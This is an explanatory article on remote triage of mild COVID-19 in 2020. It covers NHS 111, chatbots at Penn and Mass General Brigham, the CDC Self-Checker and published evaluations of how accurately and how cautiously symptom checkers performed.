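# AI triage of mild COVID-19 at home as a way to relieve hospitals

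## What was home triage of mild COVID-19 meant to do?

Home triage of COVID-19 means deciding remotely whether a person with suspected infection can stay at home or needs a clinician, an ambulance or a hospital. Health services adopted it on a large scale in early 2020, when they had no vaccine and feared more patients than their hospitals could hold. Their tools included telephone lines with scripted call handling, online questionnaires (symptom checkers), chatbots, automated text messages and, in a few places, risk scores that a computer had learned from patient records. Only the risk scores were artificial intelligence in the sense of a model learned from data. Most of the other tools applied fixed rules that people had written.

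The case for home triage was that most people who caught the virus recovered without hospital treatment. It was difficult because a minority, who might at first look no different from the rest, became dangerously ill a week or more later.

### The course of the illness in 2020

*The Epidemiological Characteristics of an Outbreak of 2019 Novel Coronavirus Diseases (COVID-19)* (Novel Coronavirus Pneumonia Emergency Response Epidemiology Team, 2020), the first large count of cases, analysed every case China had reported by 11 February 2020. Of the 44,672 people with a positive test, 80.9% had mild illness. A later review, *From asymptomatic to critical illness*, reports that 13.8% of cases were severe and 4.7% were in the most serious category. In the Chinese count, 2.3% of confirmed patients died. The death rate was 14.8% among people aged 80 and over, 7.3% among those with diabetes and 0.9%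 among those who reported no other illness.

These shares cover only people whom the authorities had found and tested. They leave out people with a slight cough who never saw a doctor, so the true share of mild infections was probably higher. A bigger problem for triage is that the grades most likely record how ill each patient eventually became, since every death was in the critical group. A call handler can't know that outcome. On the third day of fever, a person who will recover within days and a person who will need a ventilator can give the same answers.

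Patients who got worse tended to do so in the second week of illness. *Patterns of Deterioration in Moderate Patients With COVID-19* covers 1,168 people with moderate illness in the hospitals of Guangdong province between January and March 2020. Of these, 148 (13%) became severely or critically ill, at a median of 11 days after their first symptoms, with the middle half between day 9 and day 14. Among patients over 50, the share was above 20%. About one in eight severe cases then became critical, typically within three days. *From asymptomatic to critical illness* gives slightly earlier timings, with respiratory distress on day 8 on average, acute respiratory distress syndrome (inflamed lungs that can no longer supply enough oxygen) on day 9 and mechanical ventilation at about day 10 or 11.

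The Guangdong patients were already in hospital with moderate disease, so their 13% doesn't show how often people at home with a cough got worse. The timing is more useful. Someone who called for advice on day 3 was probably still a week away from the most dangerous period, so a sound assessment that day could be out of date by then.

### Mild, moderate and severe

Doctors graded the illness partly by oxygen saturation (SpO2), the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, which a pulse oximeter estimates through the skin of a finger. The cut-offs between grades differed from scale to scale. The table compares the adult grades in the WHO (2021) care bundle with the categories of the Chinese count and a scale from BMJ Best Practice, a reference service for clinicians. The milder WHO grades are shown as BMJ Best Practice reproduces them.

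| Grade | WHO | Second scale in BMJ Best Practice | Chinese count of February 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Symptoms, but no sign of pneumonia or low oxygen | Symptoms, but no breathlessness or abnormal chest image | No pneumonia, or mild pneumonia |
| Moderate | Pneumonia with SpO2 of 90% or more | Disease in the lower airways with SpO2 of 94% or more | No such grade |
| Severe | Pneumonia plus more than 30 breaths a minute, severe respiratory distress or SpO2 below 90% | More than 30 breaths a minute, SpO2 below 94% or extensive lung damage | Breathlessness, 30 or more breaths a minute, SpO2 of 93% or less, or extensive lung damage |
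| Critical | Acute respiratory distress syndrome, sepsis or septic shock | Respiratory failure, septic shock or failure of several organs | Respiratory failure, septic shock or failure of several organs |

A patient with pneumonia and a saturation of 92% therefore has moderate disease by the WHO's definition and severe disease by the other two. The familiar claim that four in five cases were mild comes from the Chinese count, which included people with mild pneumonia, whom the WHO would class as moderate. The claim overstates the share of patients whom a service could safely leave unexamined.

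The WHO's definition is also hard to apply by telephone. Under it, an illness is mild when the patient has neither pneumonia nor low oxygen, which a doctor establishes by examining the patient or taking a measurement. In March 2020, a telephone service could do neither for a caller who had no oximeter, so it could only presume from the caller's report that the illness was mild.

### Silent hypoxia

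That presumption is weakest in silent (or "happy") hypoxia, which is low blood oxygen without a matching feeling of breathlessness. Ratnayake, Kumarihamy and colleagues (2021), in *Different Outcomes of “Silent Hypoxia” in Patients with COVID-19 Pneumonia*, describe four patients in Sri Lanka with oxygen saturation below 82% and no sign of respiratory distress. Three needed intensive care, and one died.

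Patients with COVID-19 can be short of oxygen without feeling breathless. According to Dhont, Derom and colleagues (2020), in *The pathophysiology of ‘happy’ hypoxemia in COVID-19*, a shortage of oxygen contributes rather little to breathlessness. A build-up of carbon dioxide and the effort of moving stiff or tired lungs contribute far more, and early in the disease a patient may have neither. Some of the blood passes through parts of the lung that have collapsed or filled with fluid, and leaves without picking up oxygen, but the rest of the lung is still elastic and goes on clearing carbon dioxide. The body responds by breathing faster and more deeply, and Dhont and colleagues regard this as a better warning of respiratory failure than how breathless the patient feels. Breathlessness develops as the lungs stiffen. Ora, Rogliani and colleagues (2021), in *Happy hypoxemia, or blunted ventilation?*,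 make the same point and see no evidence that breathlessness is absent in the advanced stages.

*Silent Hypoxia in COVID-19*, a study of emergency admissions in Hannover, says that the proportion of patients with silent hypoxia is unknown and that the condition also occurs in other lung diseases. Dhont and colleagues cite a group of 1,099 hospital patients in which 18.7% had reported breathlessness and 41% needed extra oxygen. Even if every breathless patient needed oxygen, more than a fifth of the group needed it without having reported breathlessness. This is only a rough indication, because some of them may have needed oxygen only later in their stay. Still, a triage script that relied on the question "Are you short of breath?" was bound to miss some people with dangerously low oxygen.

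### The pathway from first call to hospital

Home triage began when a person with symptoms rang a phone line or opened a web page. In England the number was 111, a free, 24-hour line run by the National Health Service (NHS) for urgent but non-emergency health problems. From 18 February 2020, NHS England advised people with suspected COVID-19 to contact 111 instead of going to a GP surgery or hospital (Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues, 2022, *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*).

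The next step was to sort patients. At NHS 111, a trained call handler without a clinical qualification asks questions from a program called NHS Pathways, starting with life-threatening symptoms and moving towards less urgent ones. Each route through the questions ends in a disposition, such as self-care, an ambulance or a call back from a clinician. The program matches the symptoms at the time of the call to a level of care and a time within which the caller should receive it, but does not make a diagnosis.

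Most people whom the service left at home received only advice, and after the call it was up to them to seek further help. The standard advice was to drink enough, take paracetamol and keep away from others. It should also have included safety-netting, which means telling patients which signs of worsening to watch for and whom to contact if they appear.

Under remote monitoring, the service kept in touch with patients by telephone, text message, app or a connected device. Cornelis, Christiaens and colleagues (2024), in *Remote Patient Monitoring at Home in Patients With COVID-19*, reviewed 164 studies of such schemes, covering 248,431 patients in more than 28 countries. The schemes most often checked oxygen saturation, followed by breathlessness. Some took readings once every two days and others took them continuously. Nurses often monitored the readings and referred patients to a doctor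 when the readings got worse.

Escalation means moving a patient to a higher level of care. In the schemes that Cornelis and colleagues reviewed, it might start with a request to repeat a suspicious reading, then go on to a call to the family doctor or a home visit. At the highest level, staff told the patient to go straight to hospital. Doctors in emergency departments also sent some patients home with monitoring, and hospitals monitored discharged patients in the same way.

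### Why keep people at home?

Planners worried first about emergency departments. Marincowitz and colleagues cite a British forecast that a pandemic of influenza or a similar disease could bring around 750,000 extra attendances, mostly by people who would not need admission. England's response to COVID-19 grew out of its influenza plans, according to *NHS 111's response to callers with Covid-19-related symptoms during the pandemic*, a report by HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in the English health service. Under those plans, a sick person would phone, go through a triage script and then collect an antiviral drug. In the spring of 2020 there was no such drug for COVID-19 patients at home, so the scheme could only triage callers and give them advice.

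Keeping people away from hospitals was also meant to limit infection. By 11 February 2020, 3,019 health workers in the Chinese hospitals treating COVID-19 had caught the virus, 1,716 of them with a positive test, and five had died. The Chinese team concluded that the virus was spreading inside health facilities. Patients who stay at home can't infect anyone in a waiting room, and staff don't use up masks and gowns seeing them. Cornelis and colleagues list staff exposure and the shortage of intensive care beds and ventilators among the reasons services turned to home care.

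The third hope was to keep beds for the sickest. A person with a truly mild illness would not have occupied a bed anyway, so turning that person away from the emergency department saves staff time and lowers the risk of infection but frees no bed. Beds come free only if someone whom doctors would otherwise have admitted stays at home, or if a patient goes home sooner. Such patients are sicker than the typical caller, and some schemes gave them oxygen at home. Saving beds was therefore the riskier part of the plan, and the trials and comparisons of monitoring address whether it worked.

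Early figures from Britain are consistent with fewer needless visits but don't prove that there were fewer. Emergency attendances fell by about a quarter in the first six months of the pandemic. Among patients who attended with suspected COVID-19, 15.5% died, which suggests that less ill patients had gone elsewhere. Marincowitz and colleagues attributed the fall "at least in part" to care moving to other services. Fear of infection may also have kept people away, including some who needed treatment.

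### The opposite risk

Any system that keeps people out of hospital can also keep out some who need hospital care, so that they arrive late or never. The questions may miss a serious case, or a patient may get worse after being assessed correctly and not call again. HSSIB's report raises the possibility that the strong national message to stay at home made people less willing to seek medical advice even when they got worse. Delay can be dangerous because the disease sometimes goes from severe to critical in three days.

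Telephone triage also depended on callers getting through. People in England made almost 3 million calls to NHS 111 in March 2020, a record and double the number of the previous March. This figure covers calls on every subject, and many people rang more than once, so the number of patients was smaller. According to HSSIB, the service answered only around half of the calls at that time. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, published in March 2026, confirms that many callers gave up after long delays. It also finds that some people "were not admitted to hospital when they should have been", though this finding applies to the health service as a whole, not just telephone triage.

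### How to measure the mistakes

To measure how often triage went wrong, researchers compare each decision with what later happened to the patient. They first have to define an urgent decision and a serious outcome. Marincowitz and colleagues counted a decision as urgent if it led to an ambulance, advice to go to an emergency department or a clinical assessment within four hours. They counted an outcome as serious if, within 30 days of the first call, the patient died or received treatment to support failing lungs, heart or kidneys.

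A false negative is a person whom triage leaves at home, or without urgent assessment, and who then becomes seriously ill or dies. A false negative does not by itself prove that anyone made a mistake. A caller who was well on day 3 and critically ill on day 11 is a false negative even if no doctor could have predicted the decline.

Sensitivity is the share of people with a serious outcome whom triage had marked as urgent. Specificity is the share of people without a serious outcome whom triage had marked as not urgent. Raising one usually lowers the other. A more cautious script catches more of the people in danger, but it also sends more of the others to clinicians and hospitals, which reduces the relief that triage was meant to provide.

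The negative predictive value is the share of people marked as not urgent who had no serious outcome. For a caller told to stay at home, it is an estimate of their chance of being all right. It can be high even if the service is poor, because most callers were going to recover whatever anyone told them. A line that advised every caller to stay at home would still have a high negative predictive value, with a sensitivity of zero.

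All of these measures need a recorded triage decision, so they leave out a caller who hung up after an hour in the queue, however ill the caller later became.

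## How did the triage tools of 2020 decide, and how much of it was AI?

The triage tools of 2020 were of three kinds: fixed decision rules, chatbots and learned models. Fixed decision rules are questions and cut-offs that clinicians set in advance, applied in the same way to everyone through a questionnaire or telephone script. A chatbot puts such rules into a conversation and may use language software to interpret what a user types. For a learned model, a computer uses the records of earlier patients, including how each one fared, to calculate how much each fact should count towards an estimate of risk.

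Health services mostly used fixed rules, sometimes delivered through a chatbot. Ziebart, Kfrerer and colleagues (2023), in *A Digital-First Health Care Approach to Managing Pandemics*, reviewed 22 studies of self-triage tools, 20 of them about COVID-19, and defined digital triage by its if-then rules. Callers to Michigan Medicine's hotline screened positive for symptoms if they reported at least two from a list, according to *Utility of a Telephone Triage Hotline in Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Emory University's website sorted users into low, intermediate and high risk with an algorithm first written for the 2009 influenza pandemic, according to HJF (2020), an American foundation for military medical research. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, came later. Naved and Luo (2024), in *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems*, examined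 the websites of 647 US health systems and reported that no health system had yet published such a model for processing what patients say about themselves.

In *General Characteristics and Design Taxonomy of Chatbots for COVID-19*, Lim, Custodio and colleagues (2024) classed 46% of 56 chatbots as artificially intelligent, 25% as rule-based and 25% as a mixture. These figures are limited evidence that AI was common in triage, because the count included chatbots for education and general information, and only 26 of the 56 had been released. The labels also describe how a chatbot handles language, from which we can infer little about how it decides who needs a doctor.

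The chatbot at Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, shows why that matters. Penn built it with Google and Verily, a health technology company, both to answer questions about COVID-19 and to triage people with symptoms. Chatbots of this type use machine learning to work out what a user wants to know. For triage, however, the designers expected trouble in training a bot to understand every way a patient might describe a symptom. Meer, Herriman and colleagues (2021), in *Design, Implementation, and Validation of an Automated, Algorithmic COVID-19 Triage Tool*, explain that they wrote yes-or-no questions in a fixed order instead. The questions stopped as soon as the answers settled the category, so a user with chest pain never reached the question about age. In simplified form, the rules were these:

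| What the user reported | Category | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain, severe shortness of breath, weakness or dizziness, or loss of consciousness | High severity | Call 911 or go to the nearest emergency room |
| None of the above, but milder shortness of breath, loss of fluids, fever for more than three days, or fever with a weakened immune system | Moderate severity | Ring the triage line and speak to a clinician |
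| None of the above, but a COVID-19 symptom in someone over 60, pregnant or recently delivered, with a weakened immune system or with another relevant illness | Moderate severity | Ring the triage line and speak to a clinician |
| A COVID-19 symptom and none of the above | Low severity | Follow public health guidance at home |

### The system at Mass General Brigham

Partners HealthCare, a Boston network of 11 core hospitals now called Mass General Brigham, combined a telephone hotline with a chatbot, respiratory clinics and drive-through testing sites. Lai, Wittbold and colleagues (2020), who were on the staff that built and ran the system, describe it in *Digital triage*. Nurses began answering the hotline on 9 March 2020. Its planners expected about 80% of callers to be fit to stay at home and 20% to need more care, based on the Chinese case count.

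Within a week the hotline was receiving more than 2,000 calls a day. Average waits peaked at 30 minutes, and at worst, half the callers hung up before a nurse answered. The nurses found that most callers either had symptoms or a possible exposure and wanted a test or an assessment, or were healthy and wanted advice on staying that way, and the calls from healthy people lengthened the wait for the sick.

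Partners therefore turned to Providence, a health system based near Seattle, which had built an online screening chatbot with Microsoft and used it to screen over 40,000 people in its first week. Partners adapted the chatbot for its own patients and the surrounding region, with a Spanish version. At first, a recorded message directed callers on hold to the chatbot. Later, Partners put it on its website so people could try it before calling.

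The chatbot asked about symptoms and risk factors, following guidelines from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and advice from the network's own infectious disease specialists. Users who seemed well got reassurance and educational material. Those who might need more went on to a clinician on the hotline or in a video consultation, who chose among several dispositions:

- a drive-through test, for people who met the testing criteria, were well or mildly ill and had no other relevant illness;
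- a respiratory illness clinic, for people with moderate underlying illness or with symptoms that called for an examination;
- a remote consultation with a doctor;
- the nearest emergency department, for the severely ill. On the hotline, chest pain, shortness of breath, loss of consciousness or signs of a stroke led straight there.

Partners deliberately left clinicians to assess age, sex and existing illnesses, which were some of the best-known predictors of death from COVID-19. The chatbot did only the initial screening, and clinicians made the harder judgements. But if the chatbot reassured an 80-year-old with diabetes, no clinician would consider the patient's age or diabetes.

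Lai and colleagues charted daily calls and abandoned calls from 9 March to 29 April, and how many chatbot sessions ended at each endpoint in March and April. Use of the chatbot peaked at about the same time as the number of COVID-19 patients in the network's hospitals. They concluded that the chatbot had drawn some traffic away from the hotline and removed bottlenecks. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group, and demand for advice was changing from week to week. Ziebart and colleagues found no study that demonstrated a fall in demand on health services. In Copenhagen, more than 107,000 people used an online triage tool without any documented effect on the number of calls.

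The lack of safety data is a bigger gap. The chatbot collected answers anonymously, so nobody could link them to what later happened to users, and its sensitivity and number of false negatives are unknown. Its designers aimed "not to perfect the triage of every patient" but to reassure the many worried people who were well.

### Was the chatbot AI?

Lai and colleagues describe their Boston chatbot as "simple" or "weak" artificial intelligence, and as a set of if-then branching rules that imitates the decisions of a human expert. Such programs, known as expert systems, have counted as AI for decades, but the label can mislead because the chatbot did not estimate anyone's risk from data or improve with use. When testing criteria changed, staff rewrote the rules. People can also follow this kind of rule on paper. In England, HSSIB found that call handlers on the separate Covid-19 Response Service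 at first worked from a printed booklet.

Other organisations used the term "AI" just as freely. Microsoft's *Delivering information and eliminating bottlenecks with CDC's COVID-19 assessment bot* (2020) presents the company's Healthcare Bot, the service behind the Providence and CDC tools, as AI, but the triage template that Microsoft offered its customers followed CDC protocols. The AI probably handled the conversation rather than the triage decisions. Providence used Microsoft's language processing to understand the nuances of what people wrote, which can help a program find the right question without changing what it recommends after each answer. Meer and colleagues, whose Penn tool worked much like the one in Boston, by contrast wrote that their software did not "make decisions" as some AI systems do.

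In March 2020 hospitals had few records of COVID-19 patients for a model to learn from, whereas a committee could write rules in days and a doctor could read and correct them. Providence built its tool in three days. But the cut-offs expressed clinical opinion, so a low-severity result did not come with a measured risk of serious illness. Lai and colleagues credit their chatbot with "previously unattainable speeds and precision", but they had not measured anything that could establish its precision.

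### The CDC self-checker

The CDC put its Coronavirus Self-Checker online in March 2020. The tool's decision tree came from protocols the agency drew up in 2013 for pandemic influenza, though *Engagement With the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Coronavirus Self-Checker* (Shah, Oyegun and colleagues, 2023) introduces it as a tool that uses artificial intelligence.

Users first saw advice to call 911 if they had life-threatening symptoms. They then answered questions about symptoms, exposure, age and underlying conditions, and got one of 18 messages at the end. Users aged 65 or over got advice to seek care if they either had at least two COVID-19 symptoms or were sick and had an underlying condition. Users aged 19 to 64 with a single secondary symptom and no difficulty breathing got advice to stay at home and watch for changes.

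Shah and colleagues analysed 16.7 million completed conversations from March 2020 to April 2021. About 69% ended with advice to take no action or stay at home, and 29% with advice to seek care, which could mean calling a doctor or nurse or going to hospital. The 69% is weak evidence of a large saving for hospitals, because nearly 7.5 million of the conversations were about people who did not feel sick. Among those who felt sick but reported nothing life-threatening, 59% of conversations ended with advice to take no action or stay at home. One person could have several conversations, and the CDC had no data on whether anyone followed the advice.

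Fixed rules can also give wrong advice because of errors in their logic. In the first weeks, while the CDC kept revising the decision tree, 461 conversations about people whose ribs pulled in with each breath, a sign of severe respiratory distress, ended with advice to take no action or stay at home, although the agency's own guidance called for urgent care. The error affected about 0.003% of all conversations, and Shah and colleagues recommend automated checks of the logic to catch such faults.

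### NHS Pathways

NHS Pathways, the program behind England's 111 line, is much older and broader than the COVID-19 tools. Urgent care services have used it since 2005, and it supports more than 20 million assessments a year. NHS Digital's *How it works*, last edited in 2023, divides the program into three modules.

In the first module, which covers emergencies, the call handler asks about consciousness, breathing, choking and fits, and about serious conditions that callers often identify correctly, such as a heart attack or a stroke. If an answer is serious enough, it triggers an ambulance and the questioning stops. Otherwise, the handler moves on to a picture of the body and picks a set of questions for the caller's main or worst symptom. Each answer determines the next question until the call reaches a disposition or passes to a clinician. Clinicians have their own module, where they can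 check an earlier assessment or take over a call that has become too complicated.

The online version of 111 uses the same algorithm. The NHS tells users that the more questions they get, the less serious the problem is likely to be. The system therefore recommends self-care after a long series of reassuring answers. This order is sensible for finding a cardiac arrest quickly, but it can miss silent hypoxia.

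NHS Pathways gained a COVID-19 pathway on 16 March 2020. An independent group of clinicians from the medical royal colleges normally examines changes to the system, but HSSIB found that in the early months NHS Digital agreed urgent changes before the group reviewed them.

### Recognising COVID-19 and judging urgency

A triage tool can try to determine whether a person has COVID-19 or how soon they need care, whatever the cause. The two answers can be very different. A healthy 25-year-old with a cough and an infected flatmate very likely has COVID-19 but can stay at home, while a man with crushing chest pain and no infection needs an ambulance. Contact with a known case is strong evidence of infection but almost no evidence of severity, and severe breathlessness is urgent under any diagnosis.

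Penn's tool was built to judge severity, so there was no reason to expect infection rates to differ much between its severity groups. Among people who used it, called the triage line and then took a test, 14.7% of the moderate group had the virus, as did one of the six people in each of the high- and low-severity groups, though groups of six are too small to show whether the rates differed.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Web-Based COVID-19 Symptom Checkers* (2020), the best-known early comparison of online checkers, tested only whether they recognized COVID-19. A team at Symptoma, an Austrian company with its own checker, ran 460 written cases through ten checkers as they stood in early April 2020. Fifty cases came from published reports of COVID-19. The other 410 were older cases from the *BMJ*, each with a different diagnosis but at least one symptom of COVID-19. If a case lacked the answer to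 a question, the team entered "I don't know" or, where a checker didn't offer that option, "No".

The team classified each checker's result as high, medium or low risk of COVID-19. They scored the results twice, first counting only "high" as positive and then counting "medium" as well. To correct for the surplus of controls, they drew 3,000 random samples, each with 50 COVID-19 cases and 50 controls. Their main measure, the F1 score, is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flagged cases that were COVID-19 and R is the share of COVID-19 cases that the checker flagged. A perfect checker scores 1 on both F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), and guessing scores about 0 on the MCC.

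| Checker | F1, high risk only | MCC, high risk only | F1, high or medium | MCC, high or medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoma | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Infermedica | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| CDC | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Babylon | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Cleveland Clinic | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Providence | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Apple | 0.29 | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
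| Docyet | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Ada | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Your.MD | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

The F1 scores around 0.70 are weak, because in a sample that is half COVID-19, a checker that flagged every case would score 0.67 (P = 0.5, R = 1). The CDC and Babylon checkers did only slightly better. A few lines of code that compared each patient's symptoms with the symptom frequencies published by the WHO scored 0.79 and beat eight of the ten checkers.

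Most of the checkers failed in one of two ways. Some flagged almost anyone with a fever or a cough, including many patients with other infections or lung diseases. Others required a very specific detail, such as close contact with a confirmed case, and missed most patients whose reports did not mention one. The scores also depended heavily on which verdicts the team counted as positive. The score for Providence's checker rose from 0.40 to 0.75 when the team counted "medium" as positive.

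Symptoma's first place calls for some caution because every author worked for the company. The doctors who extracted the symptoms did not know how its software would respond to them, which gives some protection against bias. Martin, Nateqi and colleagues (2020) report a similar success in *An artificial intelligence-based first-line defence against COVID-19*, with 96% of clinical cases classified correctly, but they too were Symptoma staff. Published case reports also tend to describe severe or unusual illness, so neither paper shows how well the checkers worked for ordinary users.

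The scores also don't show which checker was safest for deciding who could stay at home. The CDC told users that the Self-Checker was not meant to diagnose disease. One of the *BMJ* controls was a patient with a different lung disease who had a fever, a cough and shortness of breath. Flagging this patient as a COVID-19 case counted as an error in the comparison, but a checker that also advised prompt medical care may well have been right to do so.

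## Did online symptom checkers recognise people who needed care?

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Web-Based COVID-19 Symptom Checkers* measured whether checkers recognised the disease, but recognising it does little for a patient who needs a doctor and is advised to stay at home. Mansab, Bhatti and Goyal (2021), of the Gibraltar Health Authority, tested the advice itself in *Performance of national COVID-19 ‘symptom checkers’*. They entered 52 invented patients into the official online checkers of four countries and noted whether each was referred to some form of health care or advised to stay at home. The US checker referred 38% of the cases, the UK's 44%, Japan's 77% and Singapore's 88%.

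The American tool was the CDC's Self-Checker, and the Japanese one was on the Tokyo government's website. The British one was the COVID-19 checker on 111 online, which served England, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had their own systems. All four tools followed fixed rules.

Every invented patient had a fever. Some also had a cough, some had a cough and a long-term illness (high blood pressure, in the adults), and some had developed a cough four days after chemotherapy, which weakens the immune system. The rest were short of breath. Within each group, the team varied the patient's age, the length of the illness and the severity of the symptoms. The cases covered every grade of COVID-19 from mild to critical, as well as dangerous conditions that resemble it, such as bacterial pneumonia and sepsis (organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection).

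| Cases referred to health care | US | UK | Japan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough and fever (16 cases) | 0 | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| Cough, fever and a long-term illness (12) | 3 | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Cough, fever and a weakened immune system (12) | 12 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Shortness of breath and fever (12) | 5 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| All 52 cases | 20 (38%) | 23 (44%) | 40 (77%) | 46 (88%) |

### The patients who got advice to stay at home

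One of the 16 patients with only a cough and a fever was 72 years old and had been ill for seven days. The British checker advised the patient to stay at home, without contact with a nurse or doctor. Mansab and colleagues argue that a clinician would want at least a pulse, a temperature and an oxygen reading before agreeing, because a week of fever at 72 could mean pneumonia or sepsis. The same team had run an earlier set of 36 cases in April 2020, described in the preprint *Patient-Led COVID-19 Triage Systems and Case Fatality Rates*, and found that the British checker would have kept a 72-year-old away from clinicians even if the patient also had diabetes, asthma, heart failure and a past stroke.

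The wording of the questions contributed to this. The British checker asked whether users were so ill that they had stopped all their usual activities. Those who chose the middle answer, "I feel ill but can do some of my usual activities", still got advice to isolate at home. A patient with a week of cough and fever therefore had to be almost incapacitated before the checker put them in touch with anyone.

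The US and UK checkers also tried to grade breathlessness, and advised people with a mild form to stay at home. But in the April set, every country's system sent patients with severe breathlessness after eight days of illness to an emergency department. Most of the patients they missed had been ill for about a week and were not yet severely breathless. These misses mattered because COVID-19 tended to become dangerous in the second week.

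### What the more cautious checkers did differently

Singapore's checker was the simplest of the four. It fitted on one web page, took six answers and gave one of three results. It advised people to see a doctor if they were over 65, had another health condition or had been ill for more than four days, and to go to the emergency department if they had any shortness of breath. Japan's rules were similar, with a shorter wait for older people and those with other illnesses, who were to seek care if they had not improved after two days.

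In the American and British tools, by contrast, neither the length of the illness nor an adult's age changed the advice in any simulated case. Rules about age or days of illness matter because they can flag patients with silent hypoxia, who do not feel breathless, although the team did not simulate that condition.

Users of the Singaporean and Japanese symptom checkers also saw several reminders to contact a clinician if they got worse. On the British site, the equivalent advice was some distance from the recommendation to stay at home.

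Caution did not help in every case. The patients with a fever after chemotherapy may have had neutropenic sepsis, an infection in someone with too few white blood cells to fight it, and needed antibiotics within half an hour. None of the four checkers sent them to an emergency department. The American one suggested contacting a medical provider within 24 hours, a delay that could be fatal, yet the table above counts all 12 as successfully referred. Japan's checker, the second most cautious overall, referred only eight of them.

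The results also apply to the symptom checkers at only one point in time. The CDC kept revising its Self-Checker, and at some stage the rules for people aged 65 and over were more cautious than Mansab and colleagues found in their simulation. They submitted their paper in June 2020, so they may have tested a version that the CDC soon improved.

### A referral rate is not accuracy

The main result of the simulation was the number of patients each checker referred. By that measure, a tool that sent everyone to a doctor would have scored 100%. To measure accuracy, the team would have had to decide the right answer for each case in advance, then count both missed cases and unnecessary referrals. They judged whether each country's checker would probably have caught each diagnosis, but they gave no error rates. Some cases also have no clear right answer. For example, a young adult with a short-lived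 cough and fever probably has a mild infection. Japan's checker referred 12 of the 16 patients in the first group, and several of those 12 may have been able to stay at home.

The percentages also depend on the mix of cases, which the authors chose. Nearly a quarter of their patients had just had chemotherapy, a far larger share than among users of a national website. Without those 12 cases, the American referral rate drops from 38% to 20% and the British one from 44% to 28%. If the team had tested only cough and fever, both would have scored zero and Japan would have overtaken Singapore. The gap between the two pairs of countries remains under any of these changes, so the difference in caution was real, but the 38% does not measure the share of sick Americans whom the checker sent to a doctor.

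Written cases also don't cover every question a symptom checker asks, so somebody has to supply the missing answers. Mansab and colleagues answered "no" to any question about other illnesses unless the case mentioned one, and they treated "I'm not sure" as a sign of mild symptoms. Both choices probably made the checkers look less cautious. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of AI triage tools for emergency patients, had the same problem with its 40 cases drawn from hospital records. For one of the tools, 78% of the simulated patient's answers were negative, and the researchers could not determine how many of those symptoms the patient had denied and how many the doctor had not written down.

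A more cautious checker also sends more people to health services. The British checker handled more than 500,000 assessments a month on average, so each extra 10 percentage points of referrals would have meant about 50,000 more people a month seeking care. NHS 111 already had more calls than it could answer. Singapore, by contrast, at first admitted every patient with a positive test to an isolation ward, and it had designated clinics for people whom the checker referred. In Japan, 10,469 of the first 12,240 confirmed patients went into hospital. The checkers in both countries sent patients into systems designed to examine nearly everyone, which is close to the opposite of home triage.

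Mansab and colleagues reply that sending people home too readily could fill more hospital beds than it frees, because patients who arrive late need more intensive care. They may be right, but their simulation can't test this because it included no real patients. They also point out that Singapore's rules reduced clinics' workload somewhat by keeping young, fit people at home in the first days of illness.

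The individual cases are stronger evidence than the percentages. Any doctor can see the fault in a rule set that leaves a feverish 72-year-old at home after a week without even a phone call, and one invented patient is enough to expose it. The number of real people affected by that fault can be counted only from records of actual users and callers.

### The supposed link with national death rates

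The April preprint went much further. It added a fifth country, Norway, whose app was open only to residents, so the team applied the country's public guidance by hand. Japan's system referred all 36 cases, Singapore's 33, Norway's 29, the UK's 14 and the US's 10. (The abstract gives 33% for the UK, which would be 12 cases.) The team compared referral rates with each country's case fatality rate, meaning deaths as a share of confirmed cases, and found a correlation of −0.642 (p = 0.01), where −1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. They concluded that the American and British checkers were "likely to be contributing to the high case fatality rates" in those countries.

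The p-value of 0.01 that Mansab and colleagues report is unreliable. They correlated death rates with referral rates for three types of patient in each of five countries, which gives 15 points, and 0.01 is the p-value that 15 independent points would produce. These points are not independent, because the three from each country share a single death rate. With five independent points, a correlation of −0.642 has a p-value of about 0.24, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in four.

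The choice of countries adds to the problem. The team picked Singapore, Japan and Norway for their low death rates, and the US and the UK out of concern that theirs were high. Rich countries differ in many ways, and almost any difference between these two groups would have correlated with deaths.

Case fatality rates also depend heavily on who gets tested. By 26 April 2020 the recorded rate was 13.6% in the UK and below 0.1% in Singapore, but Singapore had done about twice as many tests per person. A country that tests mainly its sickest patients misses most of its mild cases, so its rate is higher for the same number of deaths. Age also has a large effect, so an outbreak among young people will look mild whatever the government's online advice. Differences in that advice could not plausibly explain why the UK's rate was more than a hundred times Singapore's.

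A symptom checker can affect deaths only if people use it and follow its advice. The team had usage figures only for the UK, and had no evidence that anyone who died in any of the five countries had first consulted a checker.

The version published in a journal in 2021 had 52 cases and left out Norway and the correlation. It still compared the rules of "low CFR" and "high CFR" (case fatality rate) countries, which implies a link with death rates even though it no longer calculates one. The comparison of the rules is useful, but grouping the countries by death rate adds nothing to it.

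### Language-model chatbots in 2026

General symptom checkers shared the weaknesses of the tools that governments had built in a hurry. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* tested 22 of them in early 2020 on 45 written cases that an earlier team had used in 2015. The typical app chose the right level of urgency 55.8% of the time, slightly down from 59.1% in 2015, and the apps missed more than 40% of emergencies. Few did better than ordinary people using their own judgement.

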